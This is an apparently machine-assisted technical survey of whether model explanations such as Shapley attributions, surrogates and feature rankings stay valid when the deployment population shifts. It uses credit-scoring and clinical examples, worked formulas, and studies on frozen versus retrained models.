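# Do explanations of a model remain valid when the deployment population changes?

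## What an explanation claims and what a change of population can break

Explainable machine learning describes, in terms people can follow, how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some users need such descriptions by law. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor to give specific reasons when it turns an applicant down. Developers may also cite explanations in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In either setting, an analyst computes the explanation on one set of inputs, and the model is then used on others, such as next year's applicants, patients at a different hospital, or photographs from a new camera. Whether the explanation still holds for those inputs depends on what it claims.

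A model can be written as a function f that takes an input x, such as an applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and returns an output f(x), such as an estimated probability of default. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic of that function, just as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. They write its general form as F(f, D, x), which takes the model, a probability distribution D of inputs and one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. D is easy to overlook because the user seldom sees it.

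Several kinds of explanation fit this form. An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. The best-known kind, the Shapley value (SHAP), takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction over a set of inputs, called the reference population, and divides that difference among the features. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that an analyst fits to imitate f and reads as an explanation of it. Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision, usually worked out from the nearest input for which f's decision differs. A saliency map is an attribution laid over an image to mark the pixels that mattered, and text highlights do the same for words.

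Other explanations describe the inside of a neural network. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines component attribution as scoring internal parts, such as single neurons, instead of input features. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, often learned by a network called a sparse autoencoder, used to represent those activations as a few active features.

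### Kinds of shift

Let P be the source population, the distribution of inputs on which the explanation was computed or checked, and Q the target population, the distribution of inputs the model receives in deployment after a change. Outcomes matter too, so *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) defines dataset shift as any difference between the source and target joint distributions of inputs x and outcomes y. A joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

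Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), stays the same. A lender that opens a new sales channel or drops a loan product will often see this. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, points out that such changes in mix can lower a credit model's measured performance even when its ability to rank borrowers is intact. Rising wages, the example in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), count as covariate shift only if a given income carries the same risk as before, which it probably does not if prices rise too.

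Under label shift, the overall rate of an outcome changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a default rate of 15.6% for loans issued by the online lender LendingClub in 2013 and 23.3% for those issued in 2016. Models trained on the 2013 loans ranked the 2016 borrowers about as well as the earlier ones, but their predicted probabilities were off, and adding a single constant on the log-odds scale removed 64 to 93% of the calibration error. Label shift would produce this pattern, but the cause is still open, since the public data omit unresolved loans and the later rate may partly reflect which loans had already been resolved. If the whole change were label shift, Bayes' theorem would turn a 20% risk in 2013 into a risk of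 about 29% in 2016 for an applicant with identical details. An explanation of why one applicant ranks above another could still hold after that change, but an explanation of why the risk is 20% would not.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). In 2020 the US CARES Act let many borrowers suspend payments and required lenders to report the affected accounts as current. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) concluded that recent payment history had probably become a less reliable signal of credit risk. The effect on scores lasted. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) found that the delinquency rate on car loans to subprime borrowers (those with scores below 620) rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. If every borrower's score had stayed at its 2019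 value, the 2023 rate would have been about 10%. Many people had moved up out of the subprime band, and borrowers with the same score were now a riskier group than before.

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes covariate shift as the prevalent kind in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, and changes in p(y|x) as prevalent in tabular data, where variables that affect the outcome are often missing. Lending and medicine mostly use tabular data.

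### What "still valid" can mean

Someone who asks whether an explanation is still valid may be asking about the model, the explanation's appearance, or the world, and the answers can differ.

An explanation is faithful to the model if the features or components it names really drive the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is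 wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would show what drove its output.

Fidelity, a narrower measure, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated population. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful. If income and postcode are correlated in P, a surrogate that uses postcode can match a model that uses income, until the lender expands into a region where the correlation doesn't hold. Many authors use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, and Li uses both words to mean closeness to the true relation between features and outcomes, which makes them claims about the world.

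Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. A common one alters the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. They do at least measure something separate from robustness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments that trained image classifiers to rely on the intended evidence. One training method made the models more robust to misleading shortcuts but lowered the faithfulness score of their explanations.

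Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation, being an approximation, must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and that the useful question is how faithful it is and in which parts of the input space. If an explanation is accurate in one region and poor in another, its average accuracy depends on how many inputs fall in each. A move from P to Q can therefore change the average even if the model does not change. Li proves a version of this, in which moving a modest share of the population toward a region where a simplified explanation is systematically wrong is enough to expose the error.

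Suppose a lender's model scores applicants with long credit records by their missed payments and applicants with short records by their income. Short records make up 10% of P and 60% of Q. A surrogate that uses only missed payments matches the model on every long record and, say, half of the short ones, so its fidelity is 95% on P and 70% on Q. The summary "missed payments matter most" is true of P but not of Q. But an attribution for a single applicant is faithful in both populations if it identifies the feature the model used for that person.

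That example also shows explanations changing in the aggregate while each remains faithful. Stability, meaning that an explanation looks the same across samples, sites or periods, is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness. An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compared a network trained on small pictures of clothing with networks trained on other data, using each network's attributions for clothing pictures. In some settings the attribution maps looked alike, even when the other network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Models trained for such different tasks are very unlikely to rely on the same features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on a related result from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), that a method explains nothing about a model if randomizing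 the model's weights doesn't change the method's output.

The question about the world is whether the explanation tells us how features relate to outcomes outside the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features and left out body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which is true to the model, gave body mass index no credit. Another, which is true to the data and follows its correlations, gave it some. Chen and colleagues think each version has its use. A refused loan applicant needs the first, because changing a feature that the model ignores will not change the decision. The second did better at finding the genes behind a drug response, recovering more of the 40 causal genes among 1,000 in a simulation.

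An explanation can also describe the model correctly but misrepresent the world. Li generated credit scores from a known formula and trained several accurate models on them. In the formula, credit utilization has a slightly larger average effect than delinquencies (25 points against 24). The Shapley values of one neural network reversed the order, with 22.6 for utilization and 25.4 for delinquencies. Those values may well describe that network correctly. Ewald and Bothmann (2024) say in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that importance scores tell us about the process behind the data only under certain conditions.

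Concept shift produces the same split over time. After the CARES Act, a credit model with unchanged weights would have given payment history the same influence as before, and a faithful attribution would have continued to show that influence, even though payment history had come to mean something else. Monitoring the attributions would not have revealed the problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes this kind of monitoring but acknowledges that it cannot detect concept shift, because that requires outcomes as well as inputs.

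### Frozen and retrained models

A frozen model keeps its parameters while the population changes. The same applicant gets the same output next year, and attributing that output against the same reference population gives the same result, so the attribution remains true of that prediction. Explanations that generalize over people may fail, such as a ranking of the most important features, a surrogate model, or a statement that the model treats applicants in a certain way.

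When developers retrain a model by refitting it on newer data, the result is a different function. An old explanation may still fit it, but confirming this requires revalidation, which means testing again whether a claim holds after the model, its users or its setting has changed. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, draw a related distinction between a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a learning procedure that analysts refit on many samples, and to the process that generates the data. A score for one fixed model does not justify claims about the next fit. A score for the procedure does carry over to new fits, but only if their samples come from the same population, which is no longer true after the population shifts.

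*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured both situations on a public dataset of transactions labelled for fraud. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, which flags a transaction as anomalous when random splits of the data quickly separate it from the rest, on the earliest 60% of the records and then froze it. In the next four periods, more than half of the input features shifted significantly, while tests found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Ozechi then replaced the five features that each attribution ranked highest with their training-period medians and recorded how much the model's score changed.

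For the frozen model, the average movement fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative drop of 9.1%, although the ranking of features changed little from one period to the next. Ozechi interprets the drop as a loss of fidelity, in the sense of faithfulness. But the movement could have fallen even if the attributions were correct, because they were spread over somewhat more features in the later periods, and replacing five features moves the score less when a decision rests on more of them.

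The figures for retraining are easier to interpret. Ozechi refitted the model on the data accumulated up to each period and tested the frozen model's attributions on the refitted versions. The features identified by those attributions moved the new models' scores 72 to 77% as much as the features identified by the new models' own attributions, and about 14 to 16 times as much as randomly chosen features. The shortfall appeared after the first refit and did not grow. The study used one dataset and one attribution method, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to other systems.

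### Where the population enters

In the notation F(f, D, x), retraining replaces f, while a change of population brings new inputs x, and a new D if the analyst updates it. For findings about a network's internals, D is in effect a distribution of activations. For example, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a sparse dictionary's loss of faithfulness on new inputs in terms of how much certain activation statistics have changed.

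| Explanation | Where the population enters |
|---|---|
| Shapley attribution of one prediction | The reference population, which supplies the average prediction and the values that stand in for absent features |
| Ranking of features over many people | The choice of people to average over |
| Surrogate | The inputs used to fit it and those used to score its fidelity |
| Recourse | The data behind any limit on which changes count as realistic, and the data for the next retraining |
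| Saliency map or text highlight | The baseline input, where the method uses one, and the examples used to check the method |
| Finding about an internal component | The inputs on which researchers measured or altered the component |
| Probe or sparse dictionary | The activations used to fit it |

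## How the reference population changes a Shapley attribution

A Shapley attribution explains a single prediction by comparing it with the average prediction over a reference population. If an analyst updates that population, the attribution can change even though the model, the applicant and the score stay the same.

### The definition and the linear case

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. In machine learning, the players are the model's d features, and the payoff is a value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. The model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must choose how to fill in the rest. In the most common version, the analyst keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, copies the other values from a member of the reference population, and runs the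 model on the combined row. The analyst repeats this for every member of the population and averages the outputs. v(S) is therefore the population's average prediction when S is empty and the applicant's own prediction, f(x), when S contains every feature.

The Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is the average change in v when feature i joins the known features, over every order in which the features could join:

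φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S without feature i, and the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The d values add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

For a linear model with independent features, where each feature adds aᵢxᵢ to the output, the formula becomes short. Averaging over the reference population replaces each absent feature with its mean there, μᵢ. When feature i joins, aᵢxᵢ takes the place of aᵢμᵢ, so v changes by the same amount whichever features are already in S. The average of identical amounts is that amount:

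φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The coefficient comes from the model, the value xᵢ from the applicant and the mean μᵢ from the reference population.

Suppose a default-risk score has coefficients of −0.02 on income, measured in thousands, and 3 on the debt ratio, and an applicant has an income of 50 thousand and a debt ratio of 0.40. If the reference population has a mean income of 60 thousand and a mean debt ratio of 0.30, income contributes −0.02 × (50 − 60) = 0.20 and debt contributes 3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.30. A later population has higher incomes and slightly more debt.

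| Reference population | Mean income (thousands) | Mean debt ratio | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt | Gap to average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Later | 80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Debt is the main reason for the high score against the earlier population, and income is the main reason against the later one.

Changing part of the reference population is enough to reverse the order of income and debt. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that an attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against each of its members. So if the lender gradually mixes later applicants into the earlier reference, each contribution changes in proportion to their share, and income overtakes debt once they make up about 18% of the mix.

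In a linear model, the reference population affects each feature's contribution only through that feature's mean, but this no longer holds when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. Changing only the first feature's baseline, to give (1, 0), reduces the first feature's credit to 0 and doubles the second's to 1.

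### Whether the earlier explanation was wrong

The lender's first explanation is still a correct account of why this applicant scores above the earlier population. It would be wrong only if used to explain why the applicant scores above the later one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates Shapley values to a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" The reference population supplies Q. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that people who want an explanation should choose the reference deliberately, because it is part of the question.

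Some researchers think this dependence is a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi constructed a model that adds two features, each equal to 1 or 2, and explained the input (2, 2). If the first feature equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q, their attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. The model treats the features identically, but they receive different credit whenever p and q differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value farther from its mean moves the output farther from the average, and that a value at its mean doesn't move it at all. This reply helps a user who wants to know why an output is unusual, but not one who wants to know how the model responds to a feature. In the loan example, an extra 10 thousand of income lowers the score by 0.20 under both reference populations, although income's contribution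 is three times as large under one as under the other.

The choice of reference population also changes attributions on real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a credit model on ten variables and explained its prediction for one borrower, who had defaulted although the prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important variable when they compared the borrower with all applicants or with those who had repaid. When they compared the borrower with those who had defaulted, income ranked below the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use, and the contribution of credit use changed sign.

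For this borrower, Woźnica and colleagues recommend a reference of customers who had not repaid, since the bank would want to know why the predicted risk was not higher. A refused applicant would want to know why they were not accepted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) builds the reference from inputs similar to the applicant's that would have received a different decision. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) suggests comparing a loan applicant with a "perfect candidate" who is certain to be accepted. These references also change for different reasons. A reference of borrowers who defaulted depends on outcomes as well as inputs, so concept shift can alter it even if the mix of applicants stays the same. A perfect candidate depends on the model and would stay the same until somebody retrained or replaced the model.

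### Rankings of features over a population

Analysts usually rank features by averaging the absolute values of their attributions over many people. For a linear model, this average is |aᵢ| times the average distance of feature i from its reference mean. If the feature is normally distributed with standard deviation σᵢ, and the people explained are also the reference population, the result is about 0.80 × |aᵢ| × σᵢ. A feature's importance therefore depends on how much it varies as well as on its coefficient.

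If the standard deviations in the earlier population are 20 thousand for income and 0.10 for the debt ratio, the mean absolute attributions are 0.32 for income and 0.24 for debt, so income ranks first. If the lender moves into a market where incomes vary less, with a standard deviation of 12 thousand, income's mean absolute attribution falls to 0.19 and debt ranks first. The model is the same, and a given change in income still has the same effect on the score.

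A change in the mean has a different effect, which depends on whether the analyst updates the reference. Suppose everyone's income rises by 20 thousand and the spread stays at 20 thousand. Income's importance rises from 0.32 to 0.47 if the analyst keeps the old mean of 60 thousand as the reference, because most applicants are now well above it, but stays at 0.32 if the analyst updates the reference to 80 thousand. Two teams studying the same frozen model could therefore disagree about whether income has become more important.

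*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that applies the same point to monitoring. Its model adds two features, the first spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same but the attributions change, and the paper concludes that attributions can reveal a shift that does not show up in the predictions. The linear formula shows that this works only if the reference stays fixed. If the analyst recomputes the means on the new data, each attribution again runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and no longer reveals the shift.

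### Interventional and conditional values

The value function used so far fills in the absent features regardless of the known ones. Researchers call it interventional, or marginal, because it corresponds to setting some inputs by hand and leaving the others alone. The conditional, or observational, version averages the model's output only over people who share the applicant's known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent.

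Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. In their example population, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a person with the value 1, interventional Shapley values give the first feature ½ and the second 0. Conditional values give each feature ¼, because knowing the second feature is enough to know the first.

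Janzing and colleagues favor the interventional method because an explanation of a program should describe what happens when its inputs change, and changing one input does not change the others. Defenders of conditional values object that this method runs the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Janzing and colleagues reply that the program's inputs are numbers, distinct from a person's real features, and that it returns an output even for impossible combinations. This answers the conceptual objection, but a practical one remains, because the training data do little to constrain the model on such inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the model's behavior on these inputs, and the manipulation this makes possible, among the known weaknesses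 of SHAP.

Chen and colleagues call interventional values true to the model and conditional values true to the data. They tested the loan case by ranking each LendingClub applicant's features by Shapley value, then setting them to their average values one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The test favours interventional values almost by construction, because in a linear model they measure exactly the effect of setting a feature to its mean. Conditional values have an advantage when an auditor suspects that a model has reconstructed a sensitive feature from its correlates, since they can give credit to a feature that the developers left out. Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

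A change in correlation affects the two versions differently. Suppose income and debt in the loan example follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the earlier means, and standard deviations of 20 thousand and 0.10. The interventional contributions are 0.20 and 0.30 for every ρ. The conditional contributions, averaged over the two possible feature orders, are 0.20 + 0.125ρ for income and 0.30 − 0.125ρ for debt. If high earners carry little debt (ρ = −0.6), income contributes about 0.13 and debt about 0.38. If high earners borrow heavily (ρ = 0.6), income contributes about 0.28 and debt about 0.23, so income replaces debt as the main reason.

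That reversal is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model works, but informative for someone who uses attributions to learn about borrowers, because the relationship between income and debt has changed. A change in correlation doesn't affect interventional attributions for linear models, but where features interact, it can alter the average prediction and therefore the attributions.

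In an experiment of this kind, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the product of two features and then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no difference between the old and new data, but the attributions clearly differed. They used a conditional estimate for their tree models, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference an interventional method would have found. They also claim that a change in correlation alters the distribution of each feature's attributions in a linear model, but the formula aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) shows that this is true only of conditional values.

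*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of how features cause one another. If higher income leads people to pay down debt, income would also receive credit for the effect of the lower debt on the prediction. These values should remain valid when correlations change but the causal links stay the same, but the analyst has to know those links.

Most users get interventional values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that recent work and the most widely used software have adopted them, although the original SHAP paper defined conditional ones. An important exception is the path-dependent form of TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees. It fills in absent features according to how the training data split along the branches. Its reference population is stored in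 the model, so a model that isn't retrained keeps its old reference population unless the analyst switches methods.

### Sampling noise

Computing an attribution against every member of a large population is slow, so software usually draws a sample of rows, called the background. A new sample gives slightly different means and so slightly different attributions, even when the population hasn't changed.

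In the loan example, with 100 rows drawn from the earlier population, the standard error is 0.02 × 20 / √100 = 0.04 for income's contribution and 0.03 for debt's. If the features are independent, the gap of 0.10 between the contributions has a standard error of 0.05, so about one sample in 44 puts income ahead of debt by chance. Moving to the later population raised income's contribution by 0.40, ten times its standard error. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the population effect. An analyst can therefore test for a population effect by drawing several backgrounds from each population, explaining the same person with the same frozen model, and checking whether the results differ more between populations than within them.

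In real explanations the noise can be much worse, because several features often have contributions of similar size. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, using a different sample of 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large public credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, and it was not the same across all five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test applicants. On two smaller datasets, it differed between two runs in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. Software often samples the feature sets S as well as the rows, which adds noise, but the computation on the large credit dataset covered every set, so most of the disagreement there probably comes from the background.

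A confident prediction could still have an unstable explanation. One loan applicant in the study had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet two runs had none of their top three reasons in common. This applicant was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Using more rows makes the top features more consistent. On the large credit dataset, the set of top three features differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. Another remedy, which summarizes the population by 100 cluster centres, made repeated runs agree closely. But for a decision tree, its top three features differed from those computed on the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The cluster centres form a different reference population, so repeated runs can agree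 with each other and still differ from the result the analyst wanted. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* reports that cluster centres and the full training set gave very similar explanations of house prices. The two findings are compatible because the attributions in the credit study also differed little in size, but enough to change their order.

Refitting the model adds another source of variation. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *RoSHAP* that the top three genes for classifying cancers changed with the split between training and test data, although all three models classified the test cases perfectly. They propose refitting the model on many resampled datasets and favouring features whose attributions are large and stable. This is useful for finding genes, but for a frozen model, which will not be refitted, it overstates the uncertainty.

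The same distinction applies to the confidence intervals that Whitehouse and colleagues derived for the mean absolute and mean squared Shapley value. These intervals describe the true relation between features and outcomes, which a model only estimates. Errors in the model bias the obvious calculation, so the researchers add correction terms. They also smooth the absolute value near zero, because the usual theory fails at its sharp corner there. A frozen model's function is known exactly, so that bias disappears and only the errors from sampling people and background rows remain. After a concept shift such as the one that followed the CARES Act, the true relation differs from what the frozen model learned, so an interval for the true relation gives little information about the model.

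### When to keep the old reference and when to replace it

*RelShap* (2026) argues that taking the reference from the training data or from a larger set with the same distribution makes little difference, but that the choice starts to matter when the reference has shifted away from the training distribution. The right reference then depends on what the explanation is for.

A lender that has to account for a past decision should keep the model, reference and background rows it used at the time so that it can reproduce the reasons it gave. Anyone who tracks attributions over time should also keep the reference fixed, because updating it can hide the change they are looking for. SHAP-based drift detectors need a fixed reference for this reason.

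The reference should change when the user wants a comparison with current people. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high usually means high compared with the patients the hospital treats now. An old reference also makes the problem of impossible rows worse, because the method then combines a new applicant's income with debts and rents from years before. But a lender that changes its reference should recompute earlier attributions against the new one before comparing them with later attributions. It should also check that the difference between the populations is larger than the sampling noise.

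When developers retrain a model and update the reference population together, both changes affect the attributions. Developers can separate the two effects by first computing the new model's attributions against the old reference. The difference between these and the old model's attributions is due to retraining, and any further change after switching to the new reference is due to the population.

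In every case the user needs to know which population the explanation refers to. Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions behind it, and Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card telling users what they can and cannot conclude from a SHAP value. Such a card could state who is in the reference population, when the data were collected and how many rows the calculation used. In the loan example, the card would show that the lender compared the applicant with people who earned 60 thousand on average, and that the typical applicant now earns 80 thousand.

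## Attributions of lending and clinical models across years and hospitals

To test whether attributions carry over to a new year or hospital, researchers usually rank a model's features by mean absolute Shapley value in both populations and compare the rankings. This comparison measures stability for both frozen and retrained models. It doesn't use outcomes, so the rankings can agree even when the model no longer predicts well.

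### Measures of agreement between rankings

Spearman's correlation depends on how far each feature moves in the ranking. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that change it, so a tau of 0.8 means 10% of the pairs changed order. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and are close to 0 for unrelated ones.

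Jaccard similarity compares only the top ten features in each ranking. It divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If one of the ten features is replaced, the result is 9/11, or 0.82.

Cosine similarity uses the importance scores themselves. It multiplies each feature's two scores, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two score vectors' lengths, so the largest scores dominate the result. Suppose five features have scores of 10, 5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 in one year, and the last three scores reverse their order the next year, to give 10, 5, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Cosine similarity is 0.9997, but Spearman's correlation is 0.6 and Kendall's tau is 0.4. The change doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the model's two main drivers, but a lender that has to state four reasons for a refusal might now have to change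 one of them.

### A frozen credit model in 2017 and 2018

In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a credit model on about 1.1 million LendingClub loans issued from 2007 to 2016, using XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. Tiwari then froze the model and ranked its 18 features by SHAP importance, separately for loans issued in 2017 and in 2018. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.9959. By the formula above, two pairs of neighboring features had swapped places and the other 14 features kept their ranks. One of the swaps was between the tenth and eleventh features, since the top-ten lists had nine features in common.

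Some of the inputs had shifted considerably, as measured by the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst divides a feature's range into bins and finds the share of people in each bin in the source population, p, and in the target population, q. The index adds up the differences over all bins:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The index is 0 when the shares match. For a normally distributed feature whose spread stays the same, it is roughly the square of the change in the mean, measured in standard deviations. Credit utilization, the fraction of available revolving credit that a borrower is using, had an index of 0.33 in 2018, which would correspond to a change of 0.57 standard deviations. In the earlier loan example, average income would have to rise by about 11.5 thousand to produce the same index.

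The index compares 2018 with the training years, while the correlation compares 2018 with 2017, so the two figures do not by themselves establish that the explanation survived a large shift. Much of the shift probably did happen between 2017 and 2018, because the index for 2017 was only 0.10. Even so, the ranking would be expected to remain stable. In a frozen model without interactions, a shift in one feature changes only that feature's importance, and the ranking changes only if the feature passes a neighbor. Of the 12 features for which Tiwari reports an index, ten had index values below 0.1 in 2018.

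Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had repaid or that the lender had written off, which left 56,311 loans from 2018 and 169,300 from 2017. Many other 2018 loans were probably still being repaid, so some of the apparent change in borrowers may come from studying loans that ended early.

The model ranked borrowers about equally well in both years. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, was 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. Tiwari did not test whether the top-ranked features drove the output in either year, although Ozechi ran such a test on the fraud model.

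### A credit model retrained every year

Shivogo (2025) retrained an XGBoost model on lending data from 2015 to 2024, using all earlier years to train the model for each test year, in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*. Between consecutive years, the SHAP importances had a cosine similarity of 0.991 to 0.998 but a Kendall's tau of 0.758 to 0.912, which means that 4% to 12% of feature pairs changed order. Most of these changes seem to be among features with small scores. At most one of the top ten features changed from one year to the next.

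The data appear to be simulated. Shivogo refers to a "multi-year simulation" and "simulated recessionary conditions", names no lender, and leaves tests on real banking data to future work. If the data are simulated, the amount of drift was a design choice, and a bank cannot use the results to estimate how much its own attributions are likely to change. Shivogo also reports that income and employment became more important during the downturn, but this may only reproduce an assumption built into the simulation.

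Shivogo retrained the model each year and did not keep a frozen one for comparison, so the effects of retraining cannot be separated from those of the change in applicants. The rankings probably also look more stable than they would at a lender that trains only on recent loans, because successive models shared most of their training data. The model tested on 2024 learned from nine years of data, including all eight years used to train the model tested on 2023.

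Shivogo proposes three "adaptive" versions of SHAP. One reweights each attribution by how far the feature has shifted, one takes the reference population from a sliding window of recent applicants, and one fits a simple regression that approximates the attributions and smooths them over time. The sliding window and the regression performed best, mainly because their attributions changed less from year to year. The reported averages, about 0.995 for cosine similarity and 0.89 for Kendall's tau, are within the range of scores for ordinary SHAP.

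Even a large gain in stability would be weak evidence, since smoothing raises stability whether or not it makes an explanation more accurate. Suppose retraining halves the influence of the credit score, and an analyst reports the average of this year's and last year's attributions. The report will show the credit score with three quarters of its old influence instead of half, which is less accurate but counts as more stable because it is closer to last year's value. Reissuing the 2016 ranking every year would give a perfect stability score. The sliding window does keep the reference population current, although that changes what the attribution measures. With reweighting, the adjusted values will generally no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

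Shivogo's other tests do not settle the matter. The gap in positive prediction rates between demographic groups fell by 0.026, but the reduction came from recalibrating decisions for each group, which does not change how accurately those decisions are explained. Another test lowered applicants' credit scores by 10%, which raised the predicted probability of default by about 0.05. This confirms that the model uses credit scores, but the result does not depend on which version of SHAP an analyst prefers.

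### Whether a model's main drivers explain its behavior in other years

A more demanding test is whether the features a tool identifies can account for the model's behavior in another period. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, carried out such a test for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology. They used credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train models to predict serious delinquency among people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 and early 2012. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. Two complex ones, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used 652. Seven companies and the research team then applied their explanation tools to these models, and each tool listed the ten features that mattered most.

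The researchers first tested faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They changed all ten features on a list in the direction that should reduce risk and recorded how far the predicted default rate fell. They did the same with ten random features and with the ten features most closely correlated with those on the list. Of 16 lists based on SHAP, 14 produced a larger fall than both comparisons. Tools based on other methods had mixed results, and some did no better than random choice. These tests used the training data, so they show faithfulness only in the source population.

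Next, the researchers ran the frozen models on applicants from 2010 and 2015, combined into one dataset. AUC fell only slightly, by 0.017 for the simple models and 0.014 for the complex ones. The average predicted default rate rose by 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points respectively, but the actual rate rose by 1.7 points. The change in applicants' recorded features, as far as the models could capture its effect, therefore explains less than half of the increase. The rest suggests some concept shift, or changes in circumstances that the features did not record.

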